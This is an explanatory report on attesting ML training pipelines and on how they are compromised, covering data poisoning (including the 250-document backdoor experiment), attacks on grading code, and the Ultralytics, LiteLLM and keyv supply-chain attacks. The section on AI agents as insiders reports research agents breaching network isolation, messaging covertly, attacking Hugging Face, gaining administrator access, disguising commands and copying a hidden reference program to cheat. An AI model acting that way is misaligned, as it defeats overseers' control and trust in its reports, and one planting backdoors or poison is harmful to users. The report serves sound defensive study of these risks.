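# Attesting the build and training pipeline of machine-learning models: what is covered and how coverage is measured

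## What attestation is and what a training pipeline contains

Attestation is signed evidence about how software or a machine-learning model was made: which code and data went in, which machines were used, and which system controlled the process. The practice developed in software security because the programs people download usually come from a chain of automated steps they never see. Models come from such chains too. Suppose a company has a file of weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine how a model responds, and says it trained the model with certain code on certain data. To support that claim, it would need to show an outsider that the file came from that code and data, on a machine nobody had tampered with.

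To check how a model was trained, an outsider needs a record that some system made during the training run, in a form that resists later editing. The weights are not enough, because nobody can reliably reconstruct the training history from them. Publishing the code and data with the weights is not enough either. In *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, a joint project of the Future of Life Institute (an advocacy organisation) and the company Mithril Security, Aguirre and Millet (2024) point out that a developer could present a false or partial training set and readers could not tell.

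### Digests, signatures and statements

A digest is a short value that a cryptographic hash function computes from a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, returns 256 bits for an input of any length. Changing one byte of a weights file changes its digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest. The digest can therefore identify the file's exact contents, unlike a file name or version tag, which its owner can later point at different contents.

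A digital signature ties a message to a key. The signer keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key, and anyone with the public key can check that a holder of the private key signed that exact message. The check cannot detect whether someone else has copied the private key, so the value of a signature depends on how well the signer guards that key.

An attestation is a signed statement that makes a claim about one or more artifacts. The statement has a subject, which identifies the artifacts, usually by digest, and a predicate, which contains the claim. An envelope around the statement carries the signature, which indicates only who made the claim. If the company signed just the digest of its weights, the signature would convey much less. *Software attestations*, part of an industry specification called Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) that grades build systems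 in levels, explains that such a signature carries a single bit of information. The signer and the checker must agree beforehand on what it means, such as "we made this" or "this passed our tests", and each additional meaning needs another set of keys.

An invented attestation for the company's weights, in plain words, might read: "The file with this digest is the output of job 4127, which the training platform ran from 3 March to 9 April, using the code at this commit, the dataset with this digest and the software image with this digest." An attestation that records where and when an artifact was produced, by which system and from which inputs, is called provenance. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026), a position paper that does not yet report measurements, proposes six groups of claims for a training run: the data, the code, the dependencies and container image,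 the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and the random seeds), the accelerators and their drivers, and the run's own times, logs and output digests. It binds all of these to the digest of the resulting artifact, so that nobody can attach a good record to a different file. When the output digest in one statement appears as an input digest in another, a checker can trace the model's lineage back step by step.

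### Who produces evidence and who relies on it

The usual vocabulary for the parties comes from *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, the internet's technical standards body. *RFC 9334*, which is an informational document rather than a standard, distinguishes three main roles. The attester produces evidence about itself. The verifier appraises that evidence under a stated policy, typically by comparing it with known-good measurements called reference values, and issues a result. The relying party uses the result to decide what to do. In the company's case, the attester would be the training machine, the verifier might be a server that an auditor runs, and the relying party could be a regulator, a customer, or an automated system that refuses to load weights without a satisfactory result.

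One organisation may hold several of these roles. If the company that runs the training machines also runs the verifier, an outsider who sees only the verifier's result has to take the company's word for it. To trust an attester, the verifier usually relies on an endorser, such as the chip's manufacturer, to vouch that the device can sign evidence securely. An attacker who obtains the signing keys at the factory can forge evidence for every device that uses them.

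To rule out replayed evidence, a verifier can send the attester an unpredictable number, which the attester must sign together with its claims. The signature then cannot predate the number. Birkholz and colleagues note two remaining gaps. The machine may have collected the values long before it signed them, and its state may change right after signing. The second gap hardly matters for a login that takes a second, but a training job may run for weeks, and evidence from the first day is little help in establishing the machine's state weeks later.

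### Artifact, process and environment

Attestations about a model have three different objects, and confusing them is the easiest way to overestimate what a signature proves.

An artifact attestation lets a customer check that a file contains the same bytes the signer signed. This protects the customer against someone swapping the file between release and download, but it doesn't show how the signer obtained those bytes.

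A process attestation is a claim that a particular job made a particular file from particular inputs. Provenance is a process attestation meant to establish what the SLSA specification calls build integrity, meaning that the platform built the package from the correct, unmodified sources and dependencies, following the producer's recipe, and that nobody altered anything between stages. The weak point is the system that writes the record, because an intruder who controls it can train on one dataset and enter the digest of another.

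An environment attestation is a claim that a particular machine ran particular software. The machine records digests of its firmware and programs as it starts, or isolates the job in protected hardware, and a key inside the hardware signs the record. This is called remote attestation, which SLSA distinguishes from attestations about software artifacts. It can give grounds to trust a machine that issues a process attestation, but it does not identify any weights on its own, because the same machine may have used the same software to train several models on different data.

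The company therefore needs all three, joined by digests. Even then, there are gaps in what the outsider can verify. SLSA does not cover code quality or producers who intend to ship something malicious, and its rating of an artifact does not depend on the ratings of the artifact's dependencies. Models can also contain backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a rare trigger activates. Tan and colleagues state that integrity checks alone cannot rule them out. If the company declared a poisoned dataset and trained on it, the dataset's digest will match and every signature will verify.

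A valid attestation establishes that the inputs were the declared inputs. People still have to examine the data and test the model to find out whether those inputs were benign and whether the model behaves well, but they can be sure that they are examining the right data and model. Aguirre and Millet are inconsistent about this limit. They write that their system lets a verifier attest that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors. The more reliable statement comes later on the same page, where they list the detection of poisoned models and datasets among the problems that the project has yet to address.

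### The stages of a pipeline

Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, a framework from Intel Labs for recording the history of models, separate the pipeline (the sequence of operations) from the system that executes it (the schedulers, storage, login services and accelerators). Their introduction also counts the provisioning of hardware and software as a stage in its own right, between collecting the data and training. Their later four-stage model drops it, which is a pity, because a fault in the machines reaches everything that the machines produce. A pipeline for a large language model typically looks like this:

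| Stage | Takes in | Puts out |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Raw documents, filtering code, a tokenizer that splits text into units | Tokenized data files and the proportions in which to mix them |
| Container build | Source code, third-party packages, a base image | A container image: one bundle with the program and its libraries |
| Cluster provisioning | Machines, firmware, drivers, the container image, access credentials | A configured cluster that can read the data |
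| Pre-training | Data files, settings, random seed, starting weights | Checkpoints (saved states of the run) and logs |
| Post-training | A chosen checkpoint, example answers, human or machine preferences, scoring code | Further checkpoints, with the behaviour that users will meet |
| Evaluation | Candidate checkpoints, test sets, evaluation code | Scores, and a decision about which candidate to keep |
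| Packaging | The chosen weights, tokenizer, configuration | Release files, sometimes in a compressed number format |

A training run has more inputs than the phrase "code and data" suggests. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reran a middle stage of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the research institute AI2. The rerun started at step 1,907,359 of the original pre-training and loaded both the weights and the optimizer state, which includes the running averages used to compute weight updates. It then read 576 data files in an order fixed by the seed 42. It did not restore the state of the random-number generator, but this was probably harmless because the run did not use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Each later stage began from the final model of an earlier one, with its dataset pinned to a particular revision. An attestation that named only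 the starting weights would have missed the optimizer state, and two jobs that start with different optimizer states will produce different weights.

The pipeline can also branch and merge. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later model family from AI2, describes a pre-training run that began on 512 GPUs and moved to 1,024 after about nine and a half days. The team then ran two mid-training runs in parallel, merged their weights, and used evaluations to choose final checkpoints. It ran every post-training stage several times with different settings. Evaluations thus guide decisions during training as well as assess the finished model, and only a few of the many jobs contribute to the released model. Anyone who calculates coverage, the share of jobs or artifacts with adequate attestations, has to decide whether to include the abandoned ones.

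Some developers now publish much of this chain. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) comes with a repository for each post-training stage and with fixed dataset versions. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a release that includes checkpoints from every major stage from pre-training to reinforcement learning. Outsiders can study and compare these files, but their publication does not prove that one checkpoint was trained from the one before it.

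### Why retraining is a poor check

For software, reproducible builds can prove that link without requiring trust in anyone's record. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) defines a build as reproducible if any party that starts from the same source and tools obtains a bit-for-bit identical program. Several independent parties can rebuild the program and compare digests, and a mismatch reveals a tampered build server. The obvious proposal is to treat models the same way.

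Cost is one obstacle to independent checking. *Olmo 3* reports that pre-training its 32-billion-parameter model took about 47 days and post-training about 9. It puts the compute cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 an hour for each Nvidia H100 GPU. Each independent checker would have to pay for the compute again.

The other obstacle is arithmetic. Computers store most fractions approximately and round after every operation, so the order of a sum affects its result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic

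(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001, whereas 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6.

A GPU splits long sums across thousands of parallel lanes and combines the parts in an order that varies with the hardware, and sometimes from one run to the next. The order affects rounding, and a difference in the last digit carries into every later weight update. After many thousands of steps, two runs with no tampering end with different weights. Their digests don't match at all, because even a tiny difference between two files produces unrelated digests. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, a report from the company Gensyn, object to approximate checks on training because accepting weights that are merely close would leave room for an attacker, who may need only a few data points to plant a backdoor.

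Donaghy and colleagues also distinguish determinism from reproducibility, which are often confused. A computation is deterministic if it returns the same result every time on the same machine in the same environment. It is reproducible, in their stricter sense, if it returns the same bits on different hardware. PyTorch, a widely used training framework, has a deterministic mode, but *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that the guarantee covers only one release on one platform. Across platforms, processors differ in when they round during a combined multiplication and addition, whether they treat extremely small numbers as zero, and which random numbers they generate from a given seed. With conventional data loaders, changing the number of GPUs also changes the order of the training data.

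Engineers have solved many of these problems. Hatta cites work by Chen and colleagues that exactly reproduced six open-source deep-learning models and one commercial model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes deterministic training for a very large language model and reports minimal loss of speed. Parallel units of the chip used to add their results to one shared total in whatever order they finished. Now each unit writes to its own buffer, and a later step sums the buffers in a fixed order. DeepSeek wanted determinism mainly for debugging and for consistency between training and use. To repeat the training, an outside checker would still need the data, the code and a comparable cluster.

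Gensyn trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model so that an auditor can replay any single step on a consumer GPU, or even an ordinary processor, and compare the result bit for bit with the published run. To make this possible, it fixed the order of every sum, of the data and of the exchanges between machines. Nobody can replay the whole run on one such device, so the scheme relies on many volunteers who each certify some of the roughly 85,000 steps (400 billion training tokens divided by the main batch size). Donaghy and colleagues report that training is about five times slower than with standard PyTorch. That figure excludes the digest of the training state that the released run computed at every step. With the digest included, the slowdown calculated from their throughput numbers is about 6.7 times. The fivefold figure also compares 8-bit arithmetic with a 16-bit baseline. At equal precision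 and without the digests, the slowdown on the full cluster is nearly nine times.

Such a replay is stronger evidence than a signature because it does not require trusting the original machines. It works only if the developer planned for it from the beginning and gives the auditors the training data. A company that keeps its data secret, or has already trained its model in the usual way, must rely on records from the time of the run. Whoever controlled the training machines then could have falsified those records along with the model.

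## How a training environment can be compromised

An attacker needs extensive access to falsify both a model and its records, but much less to change the model alone. Most of the entry points are systems that any software company has, such as a code repository, a package server or an employee's account, and a training job relies on all of them. The last column of the table gives the kind of attestation (artifact, process or environment) that could record each change.

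| Entry point | What the attacker changes | Trace | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code and configuration, including reward and grading code | Training steps, data mixture, scoring rules | A commit, or a difference between the repository and the files the job loaded | Process |
| Dependencies and container images | Library code that runs inside the job | A new package or image digest | Artifact; process, for the list of packages used |
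| Build or scheduling service | The job's inputs, or the provenance itself | Log entries, unless the attacker edits them | Environment, for the service's own machines |
| Host firmware and operating system | Anything in the job's memory | A measurement that differs from its reference value | Environment |
| Training data | Documents, labels or filters | A changed digest, if the change comes after the first digest | Artifact and process |
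| Stored checkpoints and weights | The model itself | A digest that differs from the one recorded at saving | Artifact |
| Staff credentials | Whatever the account can reach | Activity under a real employee's name | Process, for the account name only |

### What each change leaves behind

Suppose the company trains a coding assistant by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grading program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An attacker could edit the grading program so that answers with a certain insecure function score slightly higher. This would shape the model without the attacker changing any training documents or weights directly. If the edit goes through the repository, a commit records its author and date. If the attacker edits the copy on the training machine, or overrides a setting on the command line, the repository has no record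 of the change. The provenance therefore needs digests of the files and settings that the job actually loaded. Tan and colleagues do not include graders in the claims they list for a training run. A grader may be a separate service or a model, in which case it needs its own digest.

A training job also runs a lot of code that the company did not write. A malicious release of one library has all the job's permissions, so it can read passwords or alter batches of data in memory. Attackers have targeted packages such as Ultralytics, LiteLLM and keyv. A job that installs the latest version of a package will pick up the malicious release even if the company's own code hasn't changed. Pinning each package to a digest makes the job reject that release. Downloaded models carry a similar risk because some file formats can execute code when the weights load. Tan and colleagues give the example of a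 team downloading an unsigned checkpoint in such a format, and propose a gate that quarantines the file until someone repackages it safely or supplies its provenance.

The build platform fetches the code, assembles the image, chooses the machines, passes secrets to the job and usually writes the provenance. An intruder there can falsify the platform's own process attestations, but an environment attestation might still reveal that the platform was running unfamiliar software. Records from a system the intruder doesn't control, such as the storage service's log of which files the job read, can also help.

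Whoever controls a machine's firmware or operating system can usually read and rewrite the memory of every program on it. Remote attestation can expose altered firmware but is much weaker against an attacker who breaks in after startup, because the startup measurements remain correct. Accelerators also run firmware, so an attestation record that covers only the host processor leaves out the hardware that does most of the training.

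A digest of a training file can reveal only changes made after the digest was computed. The training job can detect such a change and stop, but a file that was already poisoned when downloaded will match its digest. An insider can also attack the filters meant to remove poisoned documents. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report from the think tank IAPS (the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy), describe attackers who replace a filter with a less accurate one or corrupt the data used to develop it. They suggest periodically planting known malicious samples to check that the filter still catches them.

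An attacker with write access to storage can train a poisoned model elsewhere and replace the company's weights with it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing checkpoints and verifying them at each stage, which works well for stored files. During training, however, the weights change at every step, so there is no stable reference value to check them against. An alteration between two checkpoints ends up in the next signed checkpoint like any other update. Saving the weights after every step would help auditors locate such a change, but a 32-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter takes up 64 gigabytes, or 6.4 petabytes over 100,000 steps, not counting gradients and optimizer states.

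An attacker who steals an employee's credentials can do whatever that employee could do, and the resulting records look normal. A commit signed with an engineer's stolen key verifies as that engineer's work. Provenance can show which account launched a job, but not who was using it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people authorise each change to a dataset and each deployment, so that one stolen account is not enough to make either.

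### Who would attack, and by which route

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks by their aim. Model sabotage makes a model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run, and ordinary benchmarks should reveal most of it. Model subversion makes the model serve the attacker's interests. In its mildest form, the model has a consistent political slant, which evaluators can find by prompting it repeatedly on political topics. Backdoors are harder to find because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about secret loyalties, where a model schemes for an attacker across many situations without needing a trigger. They judge that current models can't do this but may be able to soon.

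They consider four kinds of attacker:

- **Nation-states** are the most likely in their view. They have large budgets, knowledge of unpublished software flaws, and a record of attacks on nuclear and industrial systems.
- **Insiders** are moderately likely. They already have access and know where monitoring is weak. Executives deserve particular scrutiny because they can often override security controls.
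- **Misaligned AI agents** might tamper with the training of a successor model to pass on their own goals.
- **Terrorist organisations** are moderately likely to try but less likely to succeed, since they have little money or expertise for the task.

A nation-state could use any method in the table, but a terrorist group could probably only poison public data. Banerjee and Aarne leave out ordinary criminals, who can earn more from ransomware or stealing the weights.

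Banerjee and Aarne rank data poisoning first mainly because of access. Pre-training data comes largely from the public web, so an outsider can contribute to it without breaking into anything. Their example is a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. They say the text later allowed users to bypass the model's safeguards. But an outsider cannot control whether a document survives filtering or has the intended effect. Poisoning post-training data usually requires an insider, who can study the filters first, and developers probably vet this data less strictly. The report also cites an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned samples even after researchers gave it an exact description of the attack.

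Banerjee and Aarne also argue that direct tampering with weights is easy to detect. Zeroed weights are obvious, and random noise causes a jump in the loss, the error measure that developers log throughout training. This argument is convincing for crude damage, but not for an attacker who briefly retrains a checkpoint to add a backdoor, because the loss on ordinary text may hardly move. They do worry about swapped models, but they put attacks on training infrastructure outside the report's scope while calling them quite plausible. Their ranking is therefore an expert judgement about part of the table, and gives little reason to think that grading code or the scheduler is safer than the data.

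### The 250-document experiment

Earlier research on poisoning assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, for example 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Since larger models train on more data, the attack would become less practical as models grow.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the ratio that makes the best use of a given compute budget. The team also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half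 and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They trained each of the 24 combinations of model size, data amount and poison count with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The team chose it because they could measure it during pre-training, whereas a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers can often be measured only after fine-tuning.

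The researchers generated continuations of 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but the attack did not succeed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the backdoor still worked when the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller.

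Smaller experiments gave similar results for other behaviours. Souly and colleagues resumed training of a 6.9-billion-parameter open model from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Training on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the team had mixed in the poisoned examples. The team also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the team increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

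These results do not show that 250 documents would compromise a frontier model. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and nobody knows whether the number of documents needed stays constant for much larger models. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pre-training survive realistic post-training, or whether more complex behaviours, such as harmful actions by an agent, need more examples. They also placed the documents directly in the training set, while a real attacker would have to get them past collection and filtering.

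Banerjee and Aarne go further than this evidence allows. They imagine a model with 5 trillion parameters that trains on 100 trillion tokens behind a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. An attacker would then need a thousand times as much poison, about 287 million tokens, which is still only 0.00029% of the data. The arithmetic is correct, but they assume that 250 surviving documents are enough for a model almost 400 times as large as any in the experiment. This is plausible, since larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, but the figure is still an extrapolation.

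Suppose that 250 such documents reach the company's pipeline, and that every stage is attested and run honestly. The crawler downloads the pages on which the attacker published them. The preparation job filters and tokenizes the text, and its provenance correctly lists the digests of its inputs and outputs. The training job checks that its data files match those digests, and they do. The machines' measurements equal their reference values because nobody has altered the machines. The platform then signs the provenance of the weights. Replay checks can detect data that a developer used without declaring it, but they would also pass because the poisoned documents are in the declared files.

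No step detects the poisoned data because every statement is true and no reference value exists for harmless data. Once someone finds the poison by other means, the company can use the records to look up which models trained on the affected file. If the provenance includes the order of the data, the company can also restart from a checkpoint saved before training reached that file.

### AI agents as insiders

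An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks over many steps with tools such as a command line. Agents now do much of the work for which engineers are given access to the pipeline. Banerjee and Aarne note that Boris Cherny, who created the coding agent Claude Code, reported that AI had written all the code he contributed in December 2025. At OpenAI, agents contribute to implementation and experiments but rarely do high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. An agent that edits training code with an employee's credentials has the same opportunities as a human insider. In one replay of internal tasks, OpenAI saw a model log in to other machines under its owner's account and try unsuccessfully, and without a good reason, to reach other employees' machines.

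In May 2026, OpenAI was training several research models by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that many of the training environments did not have internet access or communication between agents enabled. The agents nevertheless obtained both. The company's technical report traces the communication to tasks that depended on files the agents could not reach. One agent left a note on an internal server that supplied software packages, asking for a missing file, and others found the server's notes and added their own. The agents could exchange messages without exploiting a flaw because OpenAI had given them shared credentials for the server. By late May, agents had also exploited a weakness in the server to reach the internet.

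A larger incident followed in July, during a test of the models' ability to exploit software flaws, which OpenAI ran without the safeguards of its public products. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had intended to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test's scorer worked. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. METR did not investigate the earlier training incidents, so OpenAI is the only source for those.

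These events bear on Banerjee and Aarne's view that current models probably lack the ability to tamper with a successor's training. The reported aim was to pass a test rather than to transmit goals to a successor. But administrator access to research systems is a large part of what such tampering would require.

On 20 September an agent in another OpenAI training run got around its network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes the company as acknowledging that its safety case had assumed no access to the live internet. The run was expected to stop automatically but did not, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

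A declared isolation setting is therefore not evidence that isolation held. An attestation of the configuration could have passed verification throughout these incidents, because the agents got out through services the configuration allowed. The resulting model's provenance could also be accurate but incomplete. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from what its agents do, so web pages and other agents' messages become training inputs that no dataset digest covers. OpenAI reports that the model behind most of the July activity had trained while the unauthorised channels were open. Its review also found that training had rewarded some forms of cheating, including one case in which an agent broke into the storage location of a hidden reference program and copied the program.

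The agents' own transcripts are weak evidence of isolation too. METR found that agents had disguised some of their commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Even if so, a signed digest of a transcript shows only that nobody changed the transcript after it was signed.

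Better evidence would come from the boundary itself, through connection logs from a system that the agents cannot alter and repeated attempts to break out while the job is running. Someone also has to act on the results. An internal team at OpenAI noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. In June, an alert led responders to a test run, but the on-call staff allowed it to continue. OpenAI now argues that establishing a security guarantee once is not enough, because production environments change quickly and accidental gaps appear. It recommends using AI agents to test continuously whether the guarantees still hold.

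## Three attacks on software builds: Ultralytics, LiteLLM and keyv

Attacks on ordinary open-source packages are the best-documented attacks on build pipelines, because public registries record every release and outsiders can study the files. Attackers got malicious code into Ultralytics, a computer-vision library; LiteLLM, a gateway that lets a program call many language models through one interface; and keyv, a small JavaScript storage library that many programming tools include. They broke in at different points, and the attestations helped investigators much more in some cases than in others.

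Developers download libraries from servers called package registries, the main ones being PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Maintainers have traditionally uploaded releases with an API token, a long password that works for anyone who has it until someone revokes it. Both registries now also offer trusted publishing, which relies on the identity of an automated job instead. The maintainer tells the registry which repository and which workflow (a file of automated build steps) may publish the package. When the workflow runs, the build service, for example GitHub Actions, gives it a signed statement of its identity. The registry checks the statement and returns an upload token that is limited to one repository and soon expires (PyPI, 2025).

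The job can use the same identity to sign an attestation. It creates a key for this one purpose and obtains a certificate that ties the key to the workflow. It then signs the package's digest and adds the result to a transparency log, a public record in which anyone can detect later deletions or changes. People who download the package can then check which repository and workflow published it.

### Ultralytics, December 2024

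The first malicious version of Ultralytics, 8.3.41, reached PyPI at 20:51 UTC on 4 December 2024 and was removed about twelve hours later. According to *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), by the security company Snyk, a second malicious version, 8.3.42, followed three and a half hours after that removal and stayed up for one hour. Removing the first version had therefore not fixed the cause. On 7 December the attacker published two more malicious versions, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46.

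Ultralytics used trusted publishing. According to PyPI's post-mortem, *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), the attestations for the first two malicious versions identified the project's existing GitHub workflow as the publisher. This ruled out a stolen API token, so the malicious code was either in the source repository or added during the build. Investigators later found that the attacker had targeted the build cache, where GitHub Actions keeps files from earlier runs to save time.

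The versions published on 7 December had no attestations, and the repository had no matching activity. The attacker uploaded them with an API token that the workflow could still read. PyPI suspects that the token dated from before the project adopted trusted publishing and that nobody had revoked it.

Glenn Jocher, the chief executive of Ultralytics, claimed that the attack bypassed PyPI's provenance signing. Socket, another security company, reports that William Woodruff of Trail of Bits disputed this, pointing to the valid attestations and blaming the project's own build practices. Trail of Bits had helped build the attestation system, so Woodruff had an interest in defending it, but PyPI's records support him. The signing worked for the first pair of versions, and the attacker avoided it for the second pair by using a route the project had left open.

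Checking the attestation of 8.3.41 before installing it would not have revealed the attack. The attestation correctly identified the repository and the workflow, but it gave no information about files restored from a cache. Comparing the package with its source would have been more useful, because the malicious code was in the package but not in the source. The later versions were easier to catch because they had no attestations, but only for someone who knew that the project's releases normally had them. PyPI expected such uploads to become less effective once installation tools recorded the expected provenance of each package, which the tools did not yet do. Martin-Jones's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* then announced that Google had added PyPI attestations to deps.dev, its public site about packages. This makes the attestations easier to find, but users still have to look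 them up.

### LiteLLM, March 2026

The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a security scanner that Aqua Security develops. Trivy searches container images, file systems and configuration files for known weaknesses, and thousands of projects run it automatically in their pipelines. Trend Micro points out that a scanner needs broad read access, including to environment variables and the build machine's memory. Build services often pass passwords to a job through environment variables, so if a project scans and publishes in one job, the scanner can read the publishing credentials.

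In late February 2026 a group known as TeamPCP stole a privileged access token from Trivy's build system. *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026) traces the theft to a workflow trigger that lets an outsider's proposed change start a job with access to the project's secrets. The Trivy team disclosed the breach on 1 March and replaced its credentials but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used the remaining credentials to move 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's GitHub component (Pluto Security, *Analyzing the Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM*). Projects that requested the same version as the day before now received the attackers' code.

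LiteLLM's pipeline was one of those that ran the altered scanner, and the attackers obtained the token the project used to publish to PyPI. Two accounts trace the theft to Trivy but differ on the exact route. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* refers to Trivy's GitHub component, while Boost Security Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* describes a pipeline on CircleCI, a different build service.

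The attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and also uploaded 1.82.8. Both versions collected passwords and keys from the machines that installed them. Datadog Security Labs reports that the same campaign reached telnyx, a Python package for telephone services, three days later.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours and 32 minutes for LiteLLM, while Snyk's times add up to about three hours. The malicious versions had more than 119,000 downloads in that window. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installations a week, or about 1,700 a minute and roughly 260,000 in two and a half hours. PyPI concludes that 40–50% of installations were fetching whatever version was newest. The download count is not a count of compromised machines, because one build server may install the same package hundreds of times a day.

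Attestations played almost no part in detecting the attack. PyPI says both LiteLLM and telnyx adopted trusted publishing afterwards, which implies their earlier releases had no attestations either. A missing attestation, which exposed the later Ultralytics versions, would therefore have looked normal here. People found the malware by examining its behaviour. Thirteen users reported LiteLLM to PyPI, the first 79 minutes after the upload.

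The attack could have been prevented or detected five days earlier, on 19 March, when the scanner's tags moved. Pinning the scanner to a digest would have protected a pipeline from the change, and PyPI now recommends pinning every outside component of a release workflow this way. A pipeline that relied on tags could still have logged the digest of each tool it ran, and the log would have contained a new digest for the scanner with an old version number.

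Trusted publishing would also have made the theft less useful, because its tokens expire within minutes and a stolen one would not work days later. It would not have helped if the scanner had run inside the publishing job, where malicious code could have requested its own token.

### keyv, August 2026

The npm package keyv gets more than 150 million downloads a week, mostly because other packages depend on it. On 4 August 2026 an attacker gained control of the GitHub account of its maintainer, Jared Wray. According to Cycode, nobody has confirmed how. The table combines timelines from Datadog Security Labs' *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026) and Snyk's *Inside the keyv npm Compromise* (2026).

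| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:04 | Files that launch the malware when someone opens the project in certain coding tools enter several branches of the repository |
| 09:08 | A comment from the maintainer's account warns against publishing |
| By 09:18 | The malicious release code reaches the main branch without a merged pull request, the usual occasion for review |
| 09:35 | The project's workflow publishes keyv 6.0.0 with valid provenance |
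| 09:49 | The first public reports appear on GitHub |
| 10:09–10:28 | Ten related packages follow by the same route |
| 10:39 | npm starts removing the malicious versions |
| 11:16 | Eight of the eleven are still the default download |

The provenance of keyv 6.0.0 identified the repository, the workflow file, the version tag, the exact commit and the run that built the package. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026), an analysis from StepSecurity, reproduces the record. Every entry in it is correct, but the commit was the attacker's. The digests were correct and the signatures were genuine, so a program that required valid provenance would have accepted the package.

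Likhith contrasts this with a March 2026 attack on axios, another popular JavaScript package. The axios attacker published by hand with a stolen token, and the missing provenance was the clearest warning sign.

Somebody warned against the release in a comment at 09:08: "Do not merge or publish until the repository and credentials are investigated." Datadog attributes the comment only to the maintainer's account, which the attacker was also using, so its author is uncertain. The package was published 27 minutes later. The project's GitHub release page for 6.0.0 did not become public until 11:28, so anyone who relied on it would have learned of the new version nearly two hours late.

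Outsiders could also have found the problem by comparing files. Snyk compared the malicious release with the preceding release candidate and found that every file of compiled library code was identical. The attacker had added two files, one of them containing over 700 kilobytes of obfuscated code, and had changed the package's manifest so that npm would run them during installation. An automatic check for new installation scripts would have flagged that change. Commit signatures were a poor guide. The commit with the release code was unsigned, but GitHub had signed the commit that planted files for coding tools and displayed it as verified, because it came from the project's own automation account.

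#### How it spread, and how far

The malware was a worm, a program that spreads by itself. It searched each infected machine for credentials, including those of AI coding tools, and used npm tokens it found to publish infected versions of the victim's own packages. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) found that this required a token that could publish without two-factor authentication. The worm could also add its launch files to up to 50 branches of a repository. A developer who opened such a branch, or started a Claude Code session in it, could run the malware without installing any package. Elastic notes that the worm made these commits under the name "claude", which makes them look like an AI assistant's work.

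The published totals vary widely. A commentary in SC Media, by the marketing chief of a security company, puts the number of infected packages at more than 1,280. The technical analyses give much lower figures:

- Likhith counted 444 packages and 2,212 versions by 18:10 UTC on the day of the attack. Eleven came from Wray's own workflows and the worm published the other 433.
- Elastic, Wiz's *keyv and cacheable npm package hijacked in supply chain attack* (2026) and the public malware record OSV's *MAL-2026-11524* (2026) each give a total of more than 400 packages.
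- Penligent's *Keyv npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026), which compares several counts, cites 452 packages and 2,254 infected files from Socket's tracker on 5 August.

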